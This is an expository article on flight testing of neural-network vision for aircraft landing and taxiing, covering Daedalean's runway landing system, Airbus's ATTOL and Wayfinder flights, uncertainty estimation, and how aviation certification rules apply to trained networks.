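# Flight Testing of Machine-Learning Vision for Landing, Taxiing and Traffic Detection

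## What learned vision does on an aircraft, and how aircraft equipment is approved

Learned vision is software that interprets camera images with a neural network, a kind of program that engineers train on examples instead of writing out rule by rule. On an aircraft, it can find the runway and estimate the aircraft's position relative to it, follow the centreline of a taxiway, or detect other aircraft in the sky. Airbus, the Swiss company Daedalean and several others have flown such systems since about 2019. Aviation authorities had no settled way to certify a trained network when these flights took place, so the test teams limited the harm an error could do by restricting the flying conditions, keeping a pilot watching, or limiting the software to advice.

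### How aircraft find the runway today

Pilots of small aircraft mostly land by eye. They judge height and alignment from the shape of the runway in the windscreen, which looks long and steep when the aircraft is too high and squashed when it is too low. Many airports also have a row of lights beside the runway that show a different mix of red and white depending on the angle of approach. Landing by eye requires visual meteorological conditions, meaning weather clear enough for the pilot to fly by looking outside.

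Larger airports have an instrument landing system (ILS). One set of antennas transmits a radio beam along the runway's centreline, and another transmits a beam that slopes up from the touchdown zone, usually at about three degrees. A receiver on the aircraft measures how far the aircraft is from the centre of each beam, and the pilot or the autopilot steers to bring both deviations to zero. With the best installations, airliners can land automatically in fog. Most small airfields have no ILS.

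Satellite navigation needs less equipment on the ground. The receiver calculates the aircraft's position and compares it with the runway's stored coordinates. Correction signals from other satellites or from a station at the airport make the result more accurate. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), a report Daedalean wrote for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists the weak points. Someone can jam or counterfeit the signal, outages occur with and without notice, and both the aircraft's position and the runway's coordinates have to be very precise.

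A camera needs neither a transmitter on the ground nor a satellite signal. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an article from Acubed, Airbus's innovation centre in California, presents independence from ground equipment as the main advantage, because an aircraft that is to land itself almost anywhere cannot depend on navigation equipment at every airport. Daedalean also stressed independence from satellites. Its system computes the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its deviation from the intended glide path, much as an ILS receiver does. Because a camera fails for different reasons than a satellite receiver, the system could serve as a backup when the satellite signal is lost.

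An ordinary camera, however, captures roughly what a pilot can see, and fog obscures the view of both. Daedalean specified its system for daylight and clear weather only, so it could not guide landings in poor visibility, which is what airlines value the ILS for most. The case for the system therefore rests on landings that a pilot could also make by eye. Balduzzi and colleagues cite European figures showing that 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing, and an American report that more than 90% of accidents happen in visual conditions. The second figure reflects when private pilots fly as much as what is dangerous, but a fair-weather landing aid would still work in the weather in which most accidents occur.

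### A network that stops learning before take-off

A neural network is a long series of calculations. It takes the brightness of each pixel as a number, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored factors, called weights, and adds up the results. The final layer outputs a few numbers, such as the coordinates of the corners of a box around the runway. There are usually millions of weights, too many for engineers to set by hand, so they train the network on images paired with the correct answers. They run the network on the images and measure the error in its output, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This process is repeated over the whole collection many times.

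In symbols, write $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, and $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $n$ pairs of image and correct answer. Let $m$ measure how far apart two answers are. Training looks for weights that make the average error on the examples small:

$$E_{\text{in}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

A network can have a small $E_{\text{in}}$ and still do badly on other images, because it can memorise its examples. Safety depends on the average error over all the images the aircraft might meet, which nobody can measure directly. Engineers estimate this error using images held back from training. They use one held-back set to choose among candidate networks and keep another, the test set, away from the developers until the end.

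According to Acubed, hand-written rules for picking out a runway are too brittle outside controlled settings, whereas a neural network learns its own hierarchy of visual features from data. Balduzzi and colleagues likewise say the task could be programmed by hand, but far less accurately than the landing system requires.

Engineers fix the weights of the networks in these tests at design time, so the networks do not learn in flight. Daedalean's system, for example, gets no better at an unfamiliar runway after landing there several times. This makes an authority's task easier than the word "learning" suggests, because the same image yields the same answer on every flight until the maker installs a new version. The answer to an image that nobody has tested is still hard to predict.

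### Failure conditions and assurance levels

Authorities require more proof of safety when a failure could do more harm, and they require more harmful failures to be rarer. A failure condition is a way in which a system can fail, and its class depends on its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. In the European wording that Bentley (2024) sets out for an aviation training company, a minor failure does not significantly reduce safety, and the crew can deal with it well within their capabilities. A catastrophic failure, in the definition that Sofema Aviation Services (2023) quotes, results in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Major and hazardous failures lie between these two classes.

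| Class | Typical effect | Usual limit for large aeroplanes, per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
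| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The limits are averages per flight hour, and the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its circular on system safety for large aeroplanes, has a section on calculating them. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports the same figures at the two ends of the scale, one in a billion and one in a thousand, for the more demanding category in Europe's rules on vertical take-off aircraft. The FAA sets looser limits for light aircraft, accepting a catastrophic failure about once in a million hours for the smallest single-engine piston aeroplanes. More severe failures also require more paperwork. In the small-aircraft standard summarised by Lectromec, an engineering company, a minor failure requires only an appraisal of the design and installation, while a hazardous or catastrophic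 one also requires a formal analysis.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so engineers argue for such a figure by calculation. They combine the known failure rates of parts and show that no single breakdown is enough to cause the accident. This works for pumps and circuit boards, which break at random, but not for software, which doesn't wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right circumstances arise. Authorities therefore ask for rigour in software development instead of a probability. The development assurance levels in the last column set how much rigour is needed, from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. A function at level A needs more reviews and tests than one at level D, and people other than the developers must do more of that checking.

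### Why the software rules do not fit trained weights

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, bases assurance on traceability. Engineers break down what the system must do into high-level requirements, then into low-level ones, and then write source code to satisfy them. Reviewers check that every requirement is met by code and that every piece of code traces back to a requirement. At the more demanding levels, the tests must also exercise the structure of the code, so that no part enters service without having been run.

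These checks reveal almost nothing about a neural network. Its source code is a general routine for multiplying and adding, which is easy to trace and test, and processing a single photograph executes nearly all of it. Whether the system finds the runway depends on the weights, and no individual weight can be traced to a requirement. A reviewer cannot look at one weight and tell whether its value is right or what would change if it were slightly larger. Balduzzi and colleagues make a similar point, that people can read source code line by line but cannot inspect or understand millions of parameters one at a time.

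Balduzzi and colleagues went through the objectives of DO-178C group by group and found that those for configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the authority apply directly to a trained network. Planning needs additions, chiefly plans and standards for the data. The mismatch is in the middle of the process, where a conventional project checks source code against low-level requirements. For that check they substitute evidence of the finished network's performance, followed later by a run on an independent test set, first on the training computers and then on the equipment that will fly.

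The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took a similar view in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning. It kept requirements-based assurance for the system as a whole and proposed "learning assurance" for the trained part, meaning planned evidence that the data, training and testing make a network perform as required on new inputs. EASA wrote that it would not at first accept networks trained on labelled examples at levels A or B, because operational experience was limited and the most critical uses lacked accepted methods. This excluded any such network whose error could by itself bring down an aircraft, even if it had performed well in flight trials.

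### Who acts on the output

How serious an error is depends on how the network's output is used. In an open-loop test, the output does not steer the aircraft. The pilot flies normally while the team records the output and compares it with a reference measurement. In a closed-loop test, the output steers the aircraft, with pilots ready to take over. An advisory system, which is a type of equipment rather than a type of test, shows information to the pilot and cannot move the controls.

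Open-loop results do not necessarily hold in closed-loop flight. When a pilot flies a good approach, the camera stays close to the correct path regardless of the software's output. When the software steers, an error moves the aircraft off that path, and the next output depends on how the network handles the unusual view. Small errors may cancel out or build on each other, and a recording of a well-flown approach cannot show which. An advisory display falls between the two cases, because its errors affect the flight path only if the pilot follows it.

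EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority the machine has. In its 2024 guidance, the person makes the decisions and carries out every action at Level 1. Level 1A systems only augment what the person perceives or knows, while Level 1B systems help the person choose what to do. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions itself, but the person oversees all of them and can override any at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, either with a human safeguarding it remotely (3A) or with no supervision (3B). EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information with no link to a decision. The 2024 document gave detailed guidance for Levels 1 and 2, and EASA (2026) extended it to Level 3 only in a draft that was open for comment until 12 August 2026.

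The levels describe how software is used, so the same software can fall under several of them. Daedalean's landing system uses the same network whether it feeds a cockpit display, which makes it Level 1, or an autopilot, which makes it Level 2 or 3. The AI level does not replace the failure class, because a Level 1 display that misleads a pilot close to the ground can do more damage than a Level 2 system that adjusts something trivial.

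### The legal footing of a test flight

Uncertified equipment can fly legally with special authorisation. In the United States, the FAA grants experimental certificates for research and development, among other uses. Under their operating limitations, the operator may not carry people or cargo for hire, for example, and generally has to stay away from densely populated areas. The European counterpart is the permit to fly. It covers aircraft that do not meet the airworthiness rules, or whose makers have not yet shown that they do, but that can fly safely under defined conditions. The applicant proposes those conditions, EASA or an approved design organisation approves them, and a national authority normally issues the permit.

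In issuing either document, the authority accepts that a particular aircraft can fly under particular restrictions without undue risk. It does not find that the new equipment works, and its acceptance may rest entirely on the restrictions. A vision system that fails on every approach is acceptable on a test flight if the pilot can see the runway and land without it. For certification, however, the applicant has to show that the design meets every applicable requirement, including the limits on failure, for any operator who later flies it within its approved conditions.

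The Florida flights that Balduzzi and colleagues describe show how far a test system can be from approved equipment. They call their Cessna 182 experimental, and its computer was a commercial unit with an ordinary graphics processor. They wrote the flight software as a fast experimental platform and did not intend it to satisfy DO-178C. FAA staff observed on board, but the published report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

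### Garmin Autoland, a certified system without learned vision

Automatic landing in small aircraft is already certified and on sale. Garmin's Autoland is an emergency system for when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, or it activates itself when it detects that the pilot is not responding. According to *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification* (Ryan, 2026), it then selects an airport within reach based on runway length, distance, terrain, weather and remaining fuel. It flies there, informs passengers and air traffic control, lands, stops on the runway and shuts down the engine.

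Autoland does all this without interpreting a camera image. It gets its position from satellite navigation and the runway's location from a database, and it uses a radar altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, to determine when to raise the nose for touchdown. Engineers can write requirements for each of those steps and trace the code to them, so the usual software rules apply. The FAA first approved the system in 2020, on a Piper turboprop. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore overstated the case when they wrote a year later that general aviation had no instruments available to assist in landing.

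Regulators were still approving Autoland on more aircraft in late 2026. Daleo (2026), in *Embraer's Autoland-Equipped Phenom 300EV Obtains Triple Certification*, reported in August that the American, European and Brazilian authorities had certified a light business jet with Autoland, with first deliveries due in 2028. The Epic E1000 AX, a single-engine turboprop, followed at the end of September, and Ryan also lists approvals on Piper, Daher and Pilatus aircraft. Because Autoland depends on satellites, it is vulnerable to jamming and outages that would not affect a camera. It can also only use runways that are in its database and have published satellite approaches.

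## How a camera image becomes landing guidance

Daedalean's Visual Landing System turns camera images into landing guidance in four steps. One neural network finds the runway in the picture, and a second measures its shape. Conventional software then uses a formula to convert the shape into the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation relative to the runway) and a filter to smooth the result over time.

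### Finding the runway and locking on to it

A forward-facing camera takes six 12.3-megapixel pictures a second. The detector network outputs a box around anything that resembles a runway, along with a confidence between 0 and 1. It sometimes misses a runway in plain view or puts a box around a road. A conventional program called a tracker therefore links boxes from successive pictures into tracks, each of which should correspond to one real object. The tracker predicts where each track's box will appear in the next picture, allowing for the camera's movement. A new box close to a track's predicted position joins that track, and a box far from all the predictions starts a new track.

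The system locks on to a runway only after the network has detected it in $n$ pictures in a row. Suppose the network misses a visible runway in a fraction $p$ of pictures, and each miss is independent of the others. Write $T_k$ for the average number of pictures until the first run of $k$ detections. After a run of $k-1$, the next picture either completes the run or, with probability $p$, sends the count back to zero, so $T_k = T_{k-1} + 1 + p\,T_k$. Starting from $T_0 = 0$, this gives

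$$T_n = \frac{(1-p)^{-n} - 1}{p}$$

Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of a network with a miss rate of 0.05 that must make five detections in a row. This takes about 5.8 pictures on average, or just under one second, compared with five pictures for a network that never misses. At a miss rate of 0.3, it would take 16.5 pictures, or nearly three seconds. The Florida prototype's slower computer ran the detector only every 1.4 seconds, so 5.8 pictures would take about eight seconds.

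A second count sets how many consecutive misses make the tracker drop a runway. On a five-minute track with a miss rate of 0.1, the chance of dropping the runway at least once is 1.6% if the limit is five misses and about one in six million if it is ten. With the higher limit, though, the tracker may spend up to 1.7 seconds extrapolating the position of something the camera no longer shows.

Requiring several detections in a row works well against random false boxes, which rarely appear in the same place from one picture to the next. It does little against an object that looks like a runway in every picture, such as the river with two bridges that the system briefly tracked in Florida. The formula also underestimates the effect of misses. Glare that hides a runway in one picture usually hides it in the next few, so the delay in poor light can be much longer than the average.

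### Six numbers from a small crop

Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software cuts out a region three times the size of the runway's box and rescales it to 128 by 128 pixels. The second network, the runway extractor, turns this crop into six numbers. It must output six because a pose has six components, three for position and three for orientation.

The parallel edges of a runway converge in a photograph, and they would meet at the vanishing point if extended. The first two of the six numbers are this point's coordinates. The next three are an inclination angle, the angle between the left and right edges, and the angle of the line that bisects them. The last is the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the threshold, the near end of the runway. Moving the camera up or sideways does not shift the vanishing point, so its coordinates help show where the camera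 is pointing. The angle between the edges changes with the camera's height.

Daedalean could have trained a network to output the pose directly, but the intermediate step lets a developer or pilot draw the six numbers as an outline over the picture and see whether it fits. If the outline fits and the database entry for the runway is correct, the pose is also correct, regardless of how the network produced the numbers. However, an outline can look right and still be slightly off, which matters at long range.

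### Why the runway's width comes from a database

A runway of width $W$ at distance $d$ appears $w = fW/d$ pixels wide, where $f$ is a fixed property of the camera. Measuring $w$ in the image therefore gives only the ratio of $W$ to $d$. A runway 30 metres wide at two kilometres has the same outline as one 45 metres wide at three kilometres, provided the runway lengths and the aircraft's heights above the runways are in the same proportion. This scale ambiguity affects any single camera. Daedalean's system resolves it by looking up the runway's width in an onboard database, which also supplies the runway's slope for correcting the altitude.

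If the runway width stored in the database is 10% too small, the calculated distance and height are also 10% too small. The approach angle stays correct because it depends on the ratio of height to distance. On one Florida approach, a slightly wrong width made the system underestimate distance and height, but the glide path angle remained accurate. This error would hardly affect a pilot following the glide path, but it would affect a system that used the height to decide when to raise the nose for touchdown.

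### How half a degree becomes several metres

Height depends mainly on the angle between the runway's edges. For a level camera at height $h$ above the extended centreline, perspective gives this angle $\alpha$ as

$$\tan\frac{\alpha}{2} = \frac{W}{2h}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{W}{2\tan(\alpha/2)}$$

When the aircraft is high, $\alpha$ is small and $h$ is roughly $W/\alpha$, with $\alpha$ in radians. An error $\Delta\alpha$ causes a height error of roughly $(h^2/W)\,\Delta\alpha$, which quadruples when the height doubles. For a runway 30 metres wide and an angle error of half a degree, the calculated height is off by about 1 metre at a height of 60 metres, about 7 metres at 150 metres, and about 26 metres at 300 metres.

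Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how sensitive distance, altitude, glide path and sideways deviation are to each of the six numbers, at distances from 500 metres to three kilometres. Altitude was most sensitive to the angle between the edges when the aircraft was far away and high. When the aircraft was lined up with the runway and within one kilometre of it, errors in any of the six numbers barely affected the calculated distance, altitude and glide path. This helps because there is least room for error on the last part of the approach.

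### Estimating uncertainty with four networks

The extractor also outputs 21 numbers that describe its uncertainty: how large the error in each of the six values is likely to be, and how the errors vary together. The training images come with correct outlines but not with correct uncertainties, so the training has to produce these indirectly. For a single value with error $e$ and predicted standard deviation $\sigma$, the quantity that training minimises is, apart from a constant,

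$$L = \log\sigma + \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first term penalises a large $\sigma$ even when the answer is right. The second term is large when the network makes a big error but predicts a small $\sigma$. The average is lowest when $\sigma$ matches the typical size of the errors on similar images, which is larger, for example, for distant, blurred runways than for near, sharp ones.

This accounts for images that are hard for any network. It does not account for images unlike those in training, where a network can output a small $\sigma$ and be far off. Daedalean therefore runs four networks with the same structure, trained from different random starting weights. Such a group is called an ensemble. The networks tend to give similar answers on familiar images and more scattered ones on unfamiliar images. If network $k$ outputs the value $\hat\gamma_k$ with standard deviation $\sigma_k$,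 the system uses the average $\hat\gamma$ and the variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\sigma_k^2 + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(\hat\gamma_k - \hat\gamma\right)^2$$

If each network outputs a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees and their predictions are 9.8, 10.0, 10.2 and 10.4 degrees, the combined standard deviation is 0.46 degrees. If the predictions are instead 7, 10, 11 and 12 degrees, it rises to 1.9 degrees, although each network still outputs 0.4. A large combined value can also be a warning that an image does not resemble the training data.

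The method fails if all four networks make the same mistake, and networks with the same structure and training data may well do so. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a complete safety assessment would have to study how the four networks' failures differ.

### Smoothing with a Kalman filter

The pose from a single picture is noisy. A Kalman filter reduces the noise by combining each new measurement with a prediction. The filter takes the last pose, uses a simple model of a descending aircraft to predict the next one, and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. How far depends on which of the two is more certain. For height alone, with prediction $\hat h$ and measurement $z$, the update is

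$$h_{\text{new}} = \hat h + K\,(z - \hat h), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{meas}}^2}$$

If the prediction is 150 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the measurement is 160 metres with a standard deviation of 6 metres, then $K$ is 0.2 and the new estimate is 152 metres. The guidance therefore depends on good uncertainty estimates, because the filter follows bad measurements if the network's $\sigma$ is too small.

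Daedalean's filter does this for all six components of the pose. It uses no motion sensors or pilot control inputs, so that its output depends only on the images. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it in simulation on one straight and one curving approach, adding random errors of the size they had measured in the networks. On the curving approach, the unfiltered altitude and sideways position were very noisy. A two-second moving average reduced the noise but left some outliers, while the Kalman filter reduced the noise sharply and left no large outliers.

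The simulation assumed that errors in successive pictures were independent, although the real errors persisted for a few seconds. It also assumed that errors were centred on zero. To meet this assumption, Balduzzi and colleagues excluded one runway where the network's errors were biased, noting that the bias would have shifted the glide path vertically. A filter averages out random noise but cannot remove a constant bias, so the simulation provides little evidence about runways like the excluded one.

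### Finding the corners instead

Most other groups detect the runway's four corners and then solve for the pose. A database provides the corners' real coordinates, which also fix the scale. A search algorithm tries poses, calculates where each would put the corners in the picture, and keeps the one that best matches the detected positions. Daedalean decided against relying on corners alone because trees can hide them, they leave the picture once the aircraft passes the threshold, and a small error in one corner can cause a large error in altitude.

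Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, improved the corner method with support from Airbus's A³ unit. For each corner, their network scores the cells of a coarse grid laid over the picture, then averages the cell positions, weighted by score. This can locate a corner more finely than the grid. The average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the underlying network, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for a more conventional output layer. The networks processed 30 to 60 pictures a second on an ordinary laptop.

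The network also predicts a standard deviation for each corner coordinate, learned with the same kind of training objective as Daedalean's. The algorithm gives uncertain corners less weight when it solves for the pose. The predicted deviations matched the actual errors fairly well but were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

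They also used the predictions to check whether the corners fit together. Satellite receivers use a similar check to find a faulty signal. The check is possible because four corners provide eight coordinates and a pose has only six unknowns. The software uses the estimated pose to calculate where the corners should appear, then compares these positions with the network's. It rejects the result if the differences are much larger than the predicted uncertainties allow. In one case the network had put the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. Valentin and colleagues reproduced this error across their validation images, and the check clearly separated the faulty results from the normal ones.

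The check cannot detect corners that are wrong in a consistent way. If all four shift sideways by the same amount, a slightly different camera direction fits them almost perfectly and the differences stay small. Daedalean's six numbers do not allow such a check, because they exactly determine the six components of the pose. The corner method's two spare pieces of information give it a modest advantage.

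*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Airbus method for adding uncertainty estimates to a network that is already trained. The researchers freeze the original network and train a small addition to predict the likely error around each point. The points do not change, which matters in aviation because a change to a network's output may require new evaluation or certification. The researchers applied the method to runway corners and used the estimates to calculate position and combine it with other sensor data.

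The Kalman filter and the corner check both assume that errors follow a bell curve. Valentin and colleagues found that this assumption held well on their runway images, and Balduzzi and colleagues saw departures mostly at the extremes. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Klushyn and colleagues found that large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts and that a distribution with heavier tails fitted better. A safety case is about these extremes, and we can learn little about them from a good fit in the middle of the distribution.

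### The images behind Daedalean's networks

Daedalean trained and evaluated the extractor on more than 200,000 real pictures from approaches at 14 airports in Europe and the United States. Trained annotators marked the runway in each picture by hand, which took roughly 20 seconds per picture and over 1,100 hours in total. A separate development team inspected random samples from each batch and could accept or reject it, but not correct it. Daedalean also generated more than 30,000 synthetic pictures from 3D models of real places, for which the correct answer is known exactly. During training, the software rotated, mirrored, cropped and brightened the pictures and slightly altered the viewpoint, which produced about 100 million variants.

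Many of the real pictures are nearly identical because they were taken a sixth of a second apart. Daedalean therefore measured errors on several separate sets, some from approaches and runways not used in training. The table gives results from one stage of training. If the predicted uncertainties were right, about 68% of errors would be smaller than one standard deviation.

| Pictures tested | Median error, angle between edges | Median error, threshold distance | Angle errors within one predicted standard deviation |
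|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures held back from training | 0.4° | 1.6 pixels | 78% |
| New approaches, Florida | 0.4° | 1.8 pixels | 75% |
| New approaches, Buochs (Switzerland) | 0.5° | 1.1 pixels | 77% |
| New approaches, Brno (Czech Republic) | 0.9° | 5.8 pixels | 42% |
| Runways not used in training | 1.7° | 17.3 pixels | 22% |

On new runways the angle error was about four times as large as on the held-back pictures. By the formula above, an error of 1.7 degrees at a height of 150 metres over a 30-metre-wide runway makes the calculated height wrong by 20 to 26 metres. The predicted uncertainty was also far too small on these runways, so a Kalman filter would have given the bad measurements too much weight. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some features of its training runways and needed more varied data, a simpler design or more heavily altered pictures.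 They had not yet prepared an independent test set, so even these figures come from data the developers had available while improving the network.

The researchers also tested which parts of the picture the network used. Blurring the runway nearly always increased the error much more than blurring everything around it. The network also responded to changes near the horizon, and the horizon is a reasonable cue for the camera's orientation.

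### Runway detection on public data

Daedalean's images are private, so other researchers cannot repeat these measurements. The main public alternative is LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), which Valentin and colleagues used. The first version, from 2023, covered only airports with a single runway. Most of its images came from Google Earth, and a smaller set came from real landing videos. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extended the dataset to 260 of the world's busiest airports, most of which have several runways. It has about 110,000 synthetic images from three map services and two flight simulators, showing approaches from six kilometres down to 280 metres from the threshold.

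The team had to correct the runway coordinates before using them. An open database of the world's runways usually placed the corners a few metres from where they appeared in the images. The correct position also differed between image sources, so each source needed its own corrected list. A three-metre error in the width of a 30-metre runway would change a camera system's distance estimate by 10%, so an aircraft would need much more accurate coordinates than the database's.

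Bougacha and colleagues tested only the first step, finding the runway. They trained on about half of the airports and tested on the others. Their measure, average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses runways or reports false ones. A widely used type of detector scored 0.97 when its box had to overlap the true box by at least half, and 0.81 when the required overlap was three quarters. The looser standard is probably more relevant to a system like Daedalean's, which enlarges the box threefold before cropping.

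The detector also found 57% of runways that the aircraft was approaching from just outside the specified distances and angles, although it had not been trained to detect them. Adding these runways as training targets raised this to 95%. But the extra detections counted as errors under the strict limits, and the score under those limits fell from 0.97 to 0.87. Developers have to decide whether a detector should ignore a runway just outside its limits or report it and let other software determine whether to use it.

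A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane flight simulator did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other sources. Training on all five sources gave the best overall result. Because a detector can fail on images from a different simulator, a high score on synthetic images is weak evidence of how it will perform with a real camera. LARD 2.0 also contains only good-weather images, so its scores do not cover haze, glare or low sun.

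## Airbus ATTOL: automatic taxi, take-off and landing of an airliner

The Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL), which ran from June 2018 to June 2020, was Airbus's first large project to fly learned vision on an airliner. Airbus UpNext, a subsidiary that builds demonstrators, led the work. Most of the flights only recorded video, because Airbus needed real footage before it could use learned vision in flight. By the end of the project, an A350-1000, a long-haul airliner, had taxied, taken off and landed automatically using cameras. Airbus (2026) later called ATTOL a "rapid risk-reduction demonstrator", so it was meant to test whether the idea was feasible, not to develop a product.

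Airliners could already land automatically, but only at airports with the right radio equipment. Sébastien Giuliano, who led ATTOL, said in Aviation Week's *Airbus Advances Autonomy Project As Part Of Future-Cockpit Concept* that Airbus airliners use about 4,000 airports, of which 1,000 have an ILS, and that only a few hundred runways are suitable for automatic landing.

### The recording flights

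According to Airbus' *ATTOL Project Completion* (2020), the project made more than 500 test flights. About 450 gathered raw video for developing the algorithms, and six tested automatic flight, with five take-offs and landings each. Airbus has not described the remaining flights, of which there were more than forty. They may have been open-loop tests or checks of the cameras and computers.

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), a team that included Airbus researchers, give a different figure in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*. They report 400 flights over two years that collected video from "aircraft in operation". If this means aircraft that were flying for other reasons, the recording added very little risk, because a camera that only records cannot affect the controls.

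To train a landing network for ATTOL, Acubed's Wayfinder team needed video labelled with the correct answers. It started with a few landings at Toulouse. People had drawn boxes around the runway in only a small fraction of the images, and nobody can mark the distance to a runway by hand. The team therefore calculated the labels from the aircraft's continuous logs of its position and orientation, which give the position and orientation of the camera. It took the coordinates of the runway and its markings from satellite pictures and computed where they should appear in each image. It calculated the distance to the runway and the deviation from the correct approach path directly from the aircraft's position.

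This method labels every image at almost no cost, but it also passes on mistakes. If the camera points slightly to one side of where the engineers think it does, every calculated box is off by the same amount. Acubed's *The Role of Data Curation and Data Labeling in Vision-Based Machine Learning* warns that a well-trained network will reproduce the errors in its ground truth, the reference measurements engineers use to judge its output.

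### Eight take-offs in December 2019

The first automatic take-offs took place at Toulouse-Blagnac on 18 December 2019. Airbus (2020) reports eight take-offs in four and a half hours, with two pilots and three flight test engineers on board. The pilots lined up on the runway, engaged the autopilot, moved the thrust levers to the take-off setting and monitored the aircraft. The aircraft then accelerated along the centreline, raised its nose at the speed entered beforehand and lifted off.

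The cameras' part in this was to keep the aircraft straight. A forward-looking camera on top of the instrument panel filmed the runway, and software found the lines that converge towards the vanishing point and worked out the centreline from them. On the ground this is a fairly easy measurement. For a level camera at height $H$ that is a distance $y$ to the side of the centreline, the line leans away from the vertical in the picture by an angle $\varphi$, where

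$$\tan\varphi = \frac{y}{H}$$

When the camera is six metres above the runway, an offset of four metres makes the line lean by 34 degrees, and even half a metre makes it lean by nearly 5 degrees. At a height of 150 metres on the approach, the same four-metre offset makes it lean by only 1.5 degrees.

The crew tested the steering by starting the take-off four metres off the centreline. The aircraft moved towards the line as it accelerated, overshot it and came back. The deliberate error made this closed-loop test more informative than a take-off that starts on the centreline. A new control law, the formula that turns a measured deviation into control movements, then raised the nose, and an existing autopilot mode took over.

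Giuliano said in Avionics International's *Airbus ATTOL Project Lead Describes Technology Behind Vision-based A350 Takeoff* (2020) that Airbus had modified the flight control computer and connected it to a separate camera computer, which was "not an avionics grade platform". ONERA, the French aerospace research agency, helped combine the camera measurements with data the aircraft already had.

It is unclear how much of this used learned vision. Aviation Week mentions that some of ATTOL's algorithms used machine learning, but conventional programs have found straight converging lines for decades, and Airbus has not published which method it used for take-off. The December flights are good evidence that a camera can keep an airliner on a runway, but they may not be evidence that a neural network can do so.

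### Landing with the receivers off

Landing trials followed in mid-January 2020. The crew aligned the aircraft with the centreline on the approach and then cut off the satellite and ILS receivers. Aviation Week reports that the aircraft landed automatically five times, on two runways, and steered back to the centreline when necessary as it slowed. On the fifth landing, the team combined the vision system with an existing Airbus function that regulates braking so that the aircraft reaches a chosen exit at the right speed.

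Switching off the receivers removed the most obvious alternative to the cameras for finding the runway, but airliners also carry inertial sensors. These measure accelerations and rotations, from which the aircraft can estimate its position for a short time after losing satellite signals. How much the cameras contributed therefore depends on how far from the runway the crew switched off the receivers, which neither Airbus nor Aviation Week reports. Airbus also has not published how the system decided when to raise the nose for touchdown.

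Low sun dazzled the forward camera, so the team used the camera that monitors the main landing gear. This camera is mounted under the nose and faces backwards, so the fuselage shields it from the sun and it can still be used to follow the centreline. It also helps during take-off, once the nose has risen and the cockpit camera shows only sky. On an approach, however, it cannot show the runway ahead. For fog, Giuliano suggested sensors that work outside the visible spectrum, but ATTOL had not yet demonstrated them.

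### The April flight and Wayfinder's network

Airbus completed the full sequence of taxi, take-off and landing at Toulouse on 24 April 2020. Wayfinder's software first guided the A350 that same month, according to Stoschek in *Closed Loop Autonomous Flight Milestone*, so the January landings must have relied on other software. Georgia Tech's *The June test of the Wayfinder software was first-ever automated taxi, take-off* (2020), an article about one of the engineers, calls Wayfinder's part the Neural Landing System and says it uses deep learning to detect the runway and locate the aircraft relative to it.

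Acubed described an earlier version of this network while ATTOL was still under way. It did more in one step than Daedalean's two networks did. A shared set of layers extracted features from the whole image, and separate output layers then gave boxes around the runway and its markings, the distance, and the sideways and vertical deviations from the approach path. Sharing layers can help a network generalise because the features have to serve several tasks. The deviations had the same form as those from an ILS receiver, which autopilots can already follow. Airbus has not published how it connected them to the A350's controls.

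Because real landings were scarce, the team generated images in the X-Plane flight simulator, varying the weather and time of day and including approaches much further off course than a test pilot would fly. On these synthetic images, the estimated distance was usually within a few per cent of the true value, but the deviation estimates were less satisfactory. Acubed noted that an error of 0.1 degrees is large when the vertical scale runs only 0.7 degrees either way. At three kilometres from the runway, 0.1 degrees corresponds to about five metres of height.

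The network did not receive the runway's dimensions, though Acubed listed this as a future improvement. It presumably relied on typical runway widths or standard-size markings to estimate distance, so it could have misjudged the distance to an unusual runway. It also processed each image separately. Acubed found that the network worked "surprisingly well" on real images after training only on synthetic ones, but gave no figures, and the version that flew in April may have been different.

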